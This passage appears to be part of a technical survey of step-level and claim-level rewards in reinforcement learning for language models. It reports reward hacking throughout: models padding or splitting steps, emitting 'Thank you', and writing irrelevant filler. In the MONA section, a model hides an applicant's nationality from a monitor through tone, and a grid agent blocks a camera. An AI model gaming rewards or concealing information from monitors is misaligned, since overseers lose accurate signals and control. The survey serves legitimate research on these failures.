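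The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. On inspection, an estimated 47.6% of these were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The estimate had been 69% under the first version of the inspection rules. In many other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Counting every failure on the larger set as a wrong program would therefore have roughly doubled the count, much as an over-critical judge inflates the number of flawed positives.

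These errors are in the verdict on the whole program, so they are not cases of granularity mismatch. But the study directly measures what happens when training keeps rewarding the same mistakes.

The model trained on the original tests collected 8.4 points more reward than the one trained on the stricter tests, but scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks. A preregistered analysis put the upper bound on that gap at 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that the reward selected errors the model already made and didn't teach it to exploit the tests. That conclusion and the 47.6% share come from exploratory analyses, which Zhang labels separately from the preregistered results.

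The results probably differ from those of Egashira and colleagues' keyword experiment because the model there could learn to write "python" for a reward on any problem, whereas a gap in one task's tests helps only with that task. The 55 programs in the largest group of truly wrong programs were all different. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, likewise conclude that a model's ability to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

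Flawed positives in mathematics could resemble either case. A steady share near 30% looks like Zhang's result, but a habit such as guessing a pattern from small cases can work on many problems. The accuracy gains from FAPO also suggest that rewarding flawed solutions held back accuracy there. Zhang's result comes from short training runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out learned exploitation in larger models or longer training.

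### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

An audit can cover only the reasoning a model wrote, which the model may not have used to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off the reasoning at each token and making the model answer immediately. If the probability of the final answer hardly changes with the position of the cut, the reasoning has little causal importance. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and had another model work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

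After RLVR on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate, but the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both were low after training, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. On such tasks, a flawed step may not have affected the answer, and the model may have written a sound explanation for an answer it had already determined.

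A model's internal activity offers a partial check on this. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B, an open model. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 across 13 checkpoints of RLVR training (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so training on answers did not clearly make mistakes easier to detect internally in this small model. This is compatible with the rise in sound solutions that Wen and colleagues report, because a model can learn to produce its better solutions more often without getting better at recognizing errors.

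Yu and colleagues raised both of their measures by first training the model on a small set of good worked solutions. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Neither measure checks whether each step is valid, so a model trained this way could still depend on flawed reasoning. However, the flaws would be more likely to appear in the text, where an auditor could find them.

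## Reinforcement learning experiments with step rewards

In the worked example with four solutions, GRPO moved the probability of seven steps in the wrong direction, and five of those were sound steps in a failed solution. Step rewards offer a way to avoid penalizing such sound steps. But reinforcement learning puts far more optimization pressure on a process reward model (PRM) than best-of-N sampling does, because training keeps changing the language model's outputs in whatever way raises the score.

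### Sparing the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions from training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error. These opening steps, which the team calls the good prefix, made up 34% of a failed solution on average.

The team also used the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition to test whether good prefixes are useful. On eight problems, all 32 of the model's attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a good prefix reached the right answer. This comparison favors the prefixes, because each one got 32 continuations, which gave a problem up to 1,024 further tries. The model might have solved some of the eight with that many fresh attempts.

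During training, the researchers used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM to find the first error in each failed solution, counting the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error. Every token in a correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The algorithm then averages the rewards within each solution, averages those results over the group, and subtracts the group mean from every token's reward.

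If the four solutions in the earlier example have steps of equal length and the PRM makes no mistakes, the third solution, which is sound until its last step, averages 0.42, and the group mean is 0.60. Its five sound steps get −0.10 and its wrong step gets −0.60, whereas GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would give all six −0.50. The sound steps are therefore still slightly penalized. For a more capable starting model, the team raised such negative values to zero. The two cancelling errors in the second solution keep their full reward because the method looks for errors only in failed solutions.

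The method helps most on hard problems. Suppose every solution in a group fails, but a good prefix makes up 34% of each one. If the good prefixes receive a reward of 0.5 and the rest receives 0, the mean reward is 0.17, so the prefixes get an advantage of +0.33 and the rest gets −0.17. GRPO would get no training signal from that group because every solution would receive the same reward.

Two of the competing methods also used step judgements but turned them into a single number per solution. "Mixed" blends the average PRM score with the answer check. "Partial credit" gives a failed solution a reward that grows with the share of its steps that come before the first error. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

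| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Mixed | Partial credit | Good prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

Crediting only the prefix improved on GRPO by a modest 1.4 to 1.9 points and took about 10% more training time. The comparison with partial credit is more informative, because both methods depend on where the first error is and differ mainly in the unit of credit. Crediting only the prefix was better than partial credit by 1.7 to 3.0 points.

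The model also learned to exploit the reward. It had to number its steps, and it was rewarded for everything before the first wrong one. It therefore learned to split its reasoning into many small steps, so that text that would have been part of one large wrong step was counted as several small correct ones. Liu and colleagues stopped most of this by withholding the reward from the last part of the text before the first wrong step, which also improved accuracy. They made that part as long as the prompt because that length worked best, but they concede that it is unlikely to be right in every setting.

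### Why summed step scores reward padding

Splitting steps is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designer wanted. This is easy when the reward is the sum of the step scores. Suppose a PRM scores each step of a correct three-step solution 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Adding six restatements of the problem, each scored 0.8, would raise the total to 7.5. A wrong solution with ten harmless steps scored 0.8 each and one fatal step scored 0.1 would total 8.1, three times the total for the original correct solution.

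Negative scores for wrong steps don't solve the problem. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a solution from one of its training runs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's return is its own reward plus all later ones, and a higher return makes the step more likely. In the solution below, the first three steps only describe a plan, and the other six carry it out.

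| Step | PRM score | Return, sum form | Return, minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When step rewards are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and all six working steps less likely, including the two the PRM scored favorably. As a result, the model learned to write plans without ever solving the problem.

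The team's alternative, PURE, uses minimum-form credit. The worst step sets the return for that step and all earlier ones, and later steps get zero. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, so padding a solution no longer increases the return. In a blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they rejected the product of step scores because it can't handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

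In practice the team softens the minimum by replacing each score r_i with

r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / (exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)),

and then adding up as usual. This is the same kind of weighting that Jia and colleagues used to pool prefix scores, with the sign reversed so that low scores get the weight. At T = 1, the largest penalty in the example falls on step 5, the first wrong one. The main experiments used T = 0.1, which is closer to a true minimum.

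The team trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With minimum-form credit, the model reached 49.3% without any answer checking, compared with 48.3% when trained on answers alone. It also needed about 30% as many training steps as answer-only training to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

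These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes training on the PRM alone look better than it was. At step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The same thing happened in every run without answer checks. The model had started to write "Thank you" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its high score for such an opening could not account for the lack of a solution afterward.

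Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from one small benchmark, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for both other methods. Without AMC 2023, the three methods' averages lie between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combination also led on the other two starting models, by 2.0 to 3.8 points, so it probably helps.

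Answer checks didn't prevent every collapse either. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates.

### What the minimum and the average lose

Minimum-form credit loses some of the detail that makes step labels useful. In the table, steps 1 to 4 have PRM scores of at least 0.75 but share the penalty for step 7. Liu and colleagues set out to remove this same penalty on sound early steps. The minimum also depends heavily on one score, so a single PRM mistake can decide the reward for a whole solution. Every extra step adds another chance of a low score, and a model can respond by writing very little.

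An average is less sensitive to one bad score, which is a weakness when the step is actually wrong. Adding thirty more harmless steps to the wrong solution with the fatal step would raise its average from 0.74 to 0.78 but leave its minimum at 0.1.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared these rules in *Step-GRPO* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each. The maximum barely improved accuracy. The minimum and the average improved it more, but solutions kept getting longer. The team's own rule, which weights steps by their scores and positions and has no learned parameters, reached the highest accuracy and shortened the solutions. However, it divides the reward by roughly the logarithm of the number of steps, so a 40-step solution gets about a third less reward than a 10-step one with the same scores. The other rules had no such penalty, which may explain much of the difference in length.

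### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process rewards

The strongest case against PRMs in 2025 came from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports a successful model trained without them and lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, summarizes the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model to counter this complicates the whole process. The team tried PRMs early in the project.

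Reward hacking also occurs with reward models that score whole responses. When DeepSeek trained with one for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. The argument for checking final answers with a program is that the program is harder to exploit than a learned model, whatever unit the model scores.

Defining a step remains difficult. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) still lists a clear definition of a step as a requirement for PRMs, and it describes a method that splits solutions according to the model's confidence. The model could manipulate the numbered steps that Liu's team required. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds that some errors lie between steps that are each correct. It scores the reasoning as a whole for confidence, relevance and coherence. Choosing training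 examples by these scores, without checking any answers, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 8.8 points.

Rising ProcessBench scores show that judging steps has become much easier, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek went back to a learned grader for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, but that grader scores whole proofs.

Hacking is still a problem, as PURE's collapse at step 270 shows. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied such weaknesses much less in PRMs than in outcome reward models. "Inevitably" does seem right for a fixed PRM that is the only source of reward over a long run, but it applies less clearly to designs in which the PRM has a limited role.

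### Keeping the answer check in charge

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use the PRM's step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, because the answer check can't distinguish between the answers. Training uses ordinary GRPO for groups with both right and wrong answers, and makes no update for groups in which every answer is right.

All-wrong groups are common. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got no reward on 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of the harder DAPO-Math problems. One pass of GRPO through the data lowered these figures only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

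When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick that raises or rescales all the sums for a problem by the same amount has no effect. The proof doesn't cover padding a solution with extra steps, because that changes some sums more than others. If two failed solutions have three and six steps, and every step scores 0.5, the first step gets 0 in the short solution and +1.84 in the long one. The gate limits this problem to all-wrong groups, because the PRM has no influence when any sampled answer is right.

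The paper reports average improvements of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Because these figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, small benchmarks with low scores count heavily. For the larger model, two thirds of the 12% comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem out of 30. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

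The smaller model's results also show which part of the design matters.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answers only | 24.8% |
| PRM scores combined into one reward, no gate | 10.0% |
| PRM scores combined into one reward, with gate | 26.7% |
| Step-level PRM rewards, no gate | 21.7% |
| Step-level PRM rewards, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, both ways of using the PRM did worse than ignoring the PRM. Crediting individual steps instead of whole solutions added only about one point when the gate was used.

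The team also compared the ungated combined reward with VeriGate on hard problems. Solutions from the ungated version scored 0.51 with the PRM used in training but 0.03 with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This is good evidence that ungated training exploited quirks of the training PRM. Both models got under 2% of the answers right, though, so the claim that VeriGate improved reasoning on these problems depends on trusting the *Math-Shepherd* PRM.

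### Rewarding progress

Another way to discourage padding is to reward each step only for how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching a right answer. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines step rewards this way, using the advantage discussed in the theory of step rewards. Suppose the chance is 0.3 at the start, stays at 0.3 after a restatement of the problem, rises to 0.6 after the key idea and reaches 1 at the end. The three steps receive rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.4. The total equals the final result minus the starting chance, so restating the problem ten more times would add nothing if the estimates are accurate.

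The paper recommends measuring the chance of success with a separate model, the prover, rather than the model being trained. A prover that succeeds from every step, or from none, would give every step a reward of zero. Guiding a search with these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. As with Monte Carlo step labels, an invalid step can still earn a reward.

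### Step rewards without a learned model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul used no learned rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They compared this reward with the answer check and with three mixtures of the two.

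| Weight on steps / answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% / 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% / 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% / 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% / 100% | 53.8% |

The ten-point gap is large, but each figure comes from a single run. Accuracy also drops when a small amount of step reward is added to the answer check, which could reflect a conflict between the two signals or ordinary variation between runs. The step reward also uses more information, because it needs a worked solution, while the answer check needs only a number. GRPO still applied the result to the whole solution, so the experiment changed the unit being judged but not the unit receiving credit.

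In the paper's results on 45 questions, the reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions after training on steps alone, 40% after training on answers alone and 60% with the 90/10 mixture. Training on steps alone also missed the reference length by the widest margin, 6.5 steps on average against 3.6 for answers alone. Matching the calculations in a reference evidently doesn't ensure that they form a coherent argument. These results conflict with the abstract, which states that step rewards also gave more valid reasoning and more suitable lengths.

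### The safety argument for step feedback

Some safety researchers favour step feedback for a reason other than improving answers. Training on outcomes reinforces any strategy that leads to a high reward, whether or not anyone understands it. If a system is rewarded only for steps that an overseer approves in advance, training is less likely to reinforce long strategies that the overseer can't follow.

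Even with step rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards that come later. A step that the overseer finds harmless can therefore be rewarded for making a later check easier to fool. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The system maximizes only the current step's reward plus the overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the step will be. It can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

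The Google DeepMind team tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for both kinds of training.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A judge model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expect the same output, and then simple programs that passed them. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. Training with MONA produced better programs despite lower reward.

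In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances as sound for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. When the team swapped nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not change.

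The monitor had less effect than it appears to. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. The model probably tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and earned the reward twice, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

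In MONA, approval has to come from a forecast. When the team instead let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as approval, the hidden signals came back, because the tone of the summary influenced the frozen copy too. Monte Carlo step labels and progress rewards based on sampled completions work in the same way, so they would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

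### What MONA costs

A system trained with MONA will usually earn less of the measured reward than one trained normally. In the left-or-right example from the theory of step rewards, suppose the overseer would pick the worse action on either side and approves each turn according to what they would earn after it. The agent then turns right and earns 2/3, which is more than the overseer would earn (at most 1/2) but less than the 1 available on the left. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, with this kind of approval, MONA does at least as well as the expert who gives it.

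Overseers will reject some good steps because they can't follow them, as the MONA team accepts. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. Missing such a move in Go would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. Final-answer checks in mathematics are nearly as hard to fool as the rules of Go. When the reward can be fooled, a strange strategy with a high score may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which.

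MONA can't prevent a hack that fits within one step, such as a program that returns the expected output for each test, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. It also doesn't address hacking strategies that a model may have learned elsewhere in its training. In January 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for current systems, arguing that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

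A more capable overseer would reject fewer good steps. Farquhar and colleagues suggest consulting a research team or a prediction market, but they warn that traders in the loan example might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack.

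## Experiments with rewards for whole documents and for single claims

In mathematics, a program can usually check the final answer even when the steps are hard to judge. A biography has no final answer, so rewarding its accuracy requires checking its contents. Most researchers split the text into claims and check each one. This score is much more detailed than a single verdict, but training on it has often taught models to raise the score without giving better answers.

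### How graders split and check an answer

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that most later work builds on. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A second group marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its biographies, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

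Sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts each and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Scoring the whole text on whether every fact is right loses even more information. In the paper's opening example, 66.7% of the facts in one answer are right and 10% in the other, but both answers would score zero under that rule.

Using the score means assuming that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The score measures only precision, so it doesn't penalize omissions.

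Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so training relies on automated labelling. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. SAFE extracts claims, rewrites those with vague references so that they make sense alone, and checks whether they are relevant. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, using the surrounding sentences as context, and compares each claim with web search results. It has no relevance check because its designers argued that SAFE's also removed many verifiable claims.

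### What splitting loses

A claim can be true but useless in context. For example, a biography might name the wrong football club for its subject and then describe that club's stadium accurately. Min and colleagues' annotators marked such facts as irrelevant, and the published scores count them against the system, whereas VeriScore gives the system credit for them.

Irrelevant claims are common. When Amatya and colleagues filtered them out of long answers from several trained models, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. The true effect is probably smaller, because two of the authors checked a sample by hand and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals.

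Graders also disagree about what counts as a claim. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In one answer it counted bare song titles as claims, and in another it gave credit twice for the statement that someone was a community leader. Both human checkers thought that 24 of 300 extracted claims weren't claims.

The checkers agreed about web support for 78% of the claims they both labelled. On those claims, VeriScore was right in 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, partly because it rejects a true claim when the search finds no evidence for it. A reward built on these verdicts would therefore penalize many true claims. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers.

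### Two answers under different scoring rules

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, of which 19 are right, and another makes 5 claims, all of them right. With T for the number of claims and F for the number supported, some common rules give these scores:

| Rule | 19 of 20 right | 5 of 5 right | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, F/T | 0.95 | 1.00 | Short answer |
| Count of supported claims, F | 19 | 5 | Long answer |
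| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | Short answer |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.90 | 0.83 | Long answer |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Long answer |
| F1@K with K = 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | Short answer |

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and F/K, with F/K capped at 1. Benchmarks usually set K to the median number of claims in a pool of answers, so the ranking here can depend on which other models are in the pool. Chen and colleagues at Meta used the fourth rule as the main term in their reward. They added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this is enough to put the long answer ahead.

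The better answer depends on the reader. A pharmacist checking for dangerous drug combinations can do more harm by relying on one invented claim than a tourist reading about a cathedral can.

The all-or-nothing rule gets harsher as answers get longer. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a 5-claim answer has no errors 77% of the time and a 20-claim answer only 36% of the time. The rule also gives the same reward of zero to an answer with one error and an answer with ten. If every answer in a GRPO group contains an error, the group produces no update.

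### Crediting sentences instead of answers

Under GRPO, all of these rules still credit the whole answer, even those that judge single claims.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues also changed the unit of credit to the sentence. They placed each sentence's reward on its last token and trained with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to predict future reward. This lets tokens in the same answer get different advantages.

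Their experiment on toxic language isolates this change unusually well. An existing classifier scored text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In the whole-text version, the model received a reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the sentence version, the reward for each sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text up to and including it. If the running score starts at 0 and goes to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 over three sentences, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0. They add up to −0.6, which is the whole-text reward of 0.4 minus a constant, so both versions prefer the same texts and differ only in where in the text they give the reward.

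The team trained GPT-2 large, a small early language model, and scored the most toxic of four outputs per prompt. The average toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and to 0.081 with the sentence reward, which also kept the text more fluent. The outputs were at most 48 tokens long, only a few sentences each, so the experiment can't show how well the method works on long answers. Toxic wording is also probably easier to locate than a factual error.

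A second experiment, on long answers to questions, also favoured the finer rewards, but the two versions differed in the type of label as well as its placement. Annotators marked errors for the finer rewards and compared whole answers for the other version. Each task took about six minutes per question. Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the team labelled factual errors by sentence.

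FactAlign, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retested, adds a sentence-level term to a loss on whole answers. Its released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general-purpose data, its F1 score fell. Neither result isolates the effect of the sentence-level term.

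### Higher precision, less relevant answers

Researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with claim-based rewards that applied to the whole answer. They tested different combinations of the reward's terms for precision, the number of supported claims and relevance, and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

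| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and count | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on count | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on count | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The third row has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Rewarding the model for saying more did not reduce its accuracy, because it found general statements that were easy to get right but irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early run answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

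The relevance term fixed most of this, although its weight was only 0.1. Such a small weight can still matter because GRPO compares answers to the same question, and their precision may differ by less than 0.1. The team chose the version with precision and relevance as its main model, so its headline results come from a reward with no separate term for the count.

These results lack human validation. VeriScore produced both the training reward and the final precision scores, although it ran on different models for each.

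### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that scores each answer without splitting it, called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A search tool picks eight passages from web pages collected in advance, and a language model checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 0 if this verifier finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't, so an answer of "I don't know" receives 1.

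The team trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and with VeriScore. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to general requests.

| Model and reward | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
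| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

The paper reports that the larger model's AlpacaEval score fell by 22.8% with VeriScore and 1.4% with Binary RAR, in relative terms. Binary RAR's single verdict also reduced hallucinations more, although its advantage on long answers came from biographies. On the other long-answer benchmark, the two rewards nearly tied, at 29.2% and 29.5%.

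The trained model mostly left out claims it had been getting wrong. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When the team told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training.

A reward like this encourages very short answers, so the team penalized the model for moving away from its original probabilities. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers.

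### Why this is not a clean test of granularity

GRPO applied both rewards to the whole answer, so the unit of credit stayed the same, but the judgement changed in several ways. VeriScore requires evidence for each claim, while Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, so it doesn't penalize an invented detail that none of the passages mention. That leniency may be essential, because 76.2% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were unsupported before training, and a rule requiring support for every claim would have given nearly all the biographies a zero.

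The description of the VeriScore reward also doesn't mention a relevance term. The experiments at Meta suggest that such a term could have prevented much of the fall on AlpacaEval. The team planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a general benchmark, so it is also puzzling that the reported VeriScore model had lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes three extra runs that vary the reward. One turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off of 0.5, and general quality still declined. Another gave credit for every claim that the evidence didn't contradict, and the model wrote true but less relevant statements. In the third, the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model exploited the higher ratings it gave to certain styles.

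The missing experiment would split the answer into claims and give a reward of zero if the evidence contradicted any of them. Comparing it with Binary RAR would show whether splitting the answer does harm by itself.

Another group, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), found almost no difference between the two rewards in *Only Say What You Know*. On each of the four models with results for both, average VeriScore F1 over five benchmarks differed by less than 0.7 points between the rewards. On the two smaller Qwen models, neither reward improved the score by more than 0.2 points. Unlike a hallucination rate, F1 measures completeness, but it doesn't measure relevance, so this result doesn't contradict the AlpacaEval gap.

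### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a test of five factuality methods, including Meta's, using the same starting model and benchmarks for all. None improved substantially on the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but its biographies had shrunk to about three words.

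The study also found that Meta's reward rose, on average, with the number of filler claims (true but irrelevant ones) in a biography. One trained model, when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it knew nothing about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and 0 on relevance. By comparison, an answer that stays on the subject and gets 14 of 20 claims right scores 0.67 on precision and at most 0.1 on relevance.

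This shows that the reward favours filler, but not that training made the model write more of it. About 36% of this model's biographies contained filler, which is at the low end of the 36% to 46% range across all the methods that wrote long answers. The model that described garden designers came from a run that mistakenly omitted the relevance term, but a second run with the term included behaved much the same.

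Both runs also used far fewer training steps than the original, 400 instead of about 3,700, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They therefore provide little evidence about whether Meta's published gains are real. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, but nearly all of that loss came from the supervised training that preceded reinforcement learning.

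### Rewarding what an answer should contain

A count of supported claims treats a trivial fact and a central one alike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, replaced the count with a checklist for each question. Two language models each list the points that a good answer should cover, marking some as required, and a third merges the lists. The full reward is

0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·R,

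where G is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise, C is the share of the checklist covered, with most of the weight on required points, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

The team calls this a soft combination, but it never ranks an answer with an unsupported sentence above an answer with none, because the first can earn at most 0.5 and the second earns at least 0.5. The 5-of-5 answer in the earlier example would still score at least as high as the 19-of-20 answer, whatever the checklist contained. The checklist can change the ranking of two answers when both contain unsupported sentences or neither does. With G alone, a group of answers that all contain unsupported sentences would produce no update, but with the checklist the model can still learn from them to cover more of the question.

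The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns are averages over three of the paper's four factual benchmarks. These averages leave out the fourth, biographies written from memory, because coverage there fell below 0.05 under every reward, which distorts the published averages. The last column is the win rate against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Creative writing |
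|---|---|---|---|
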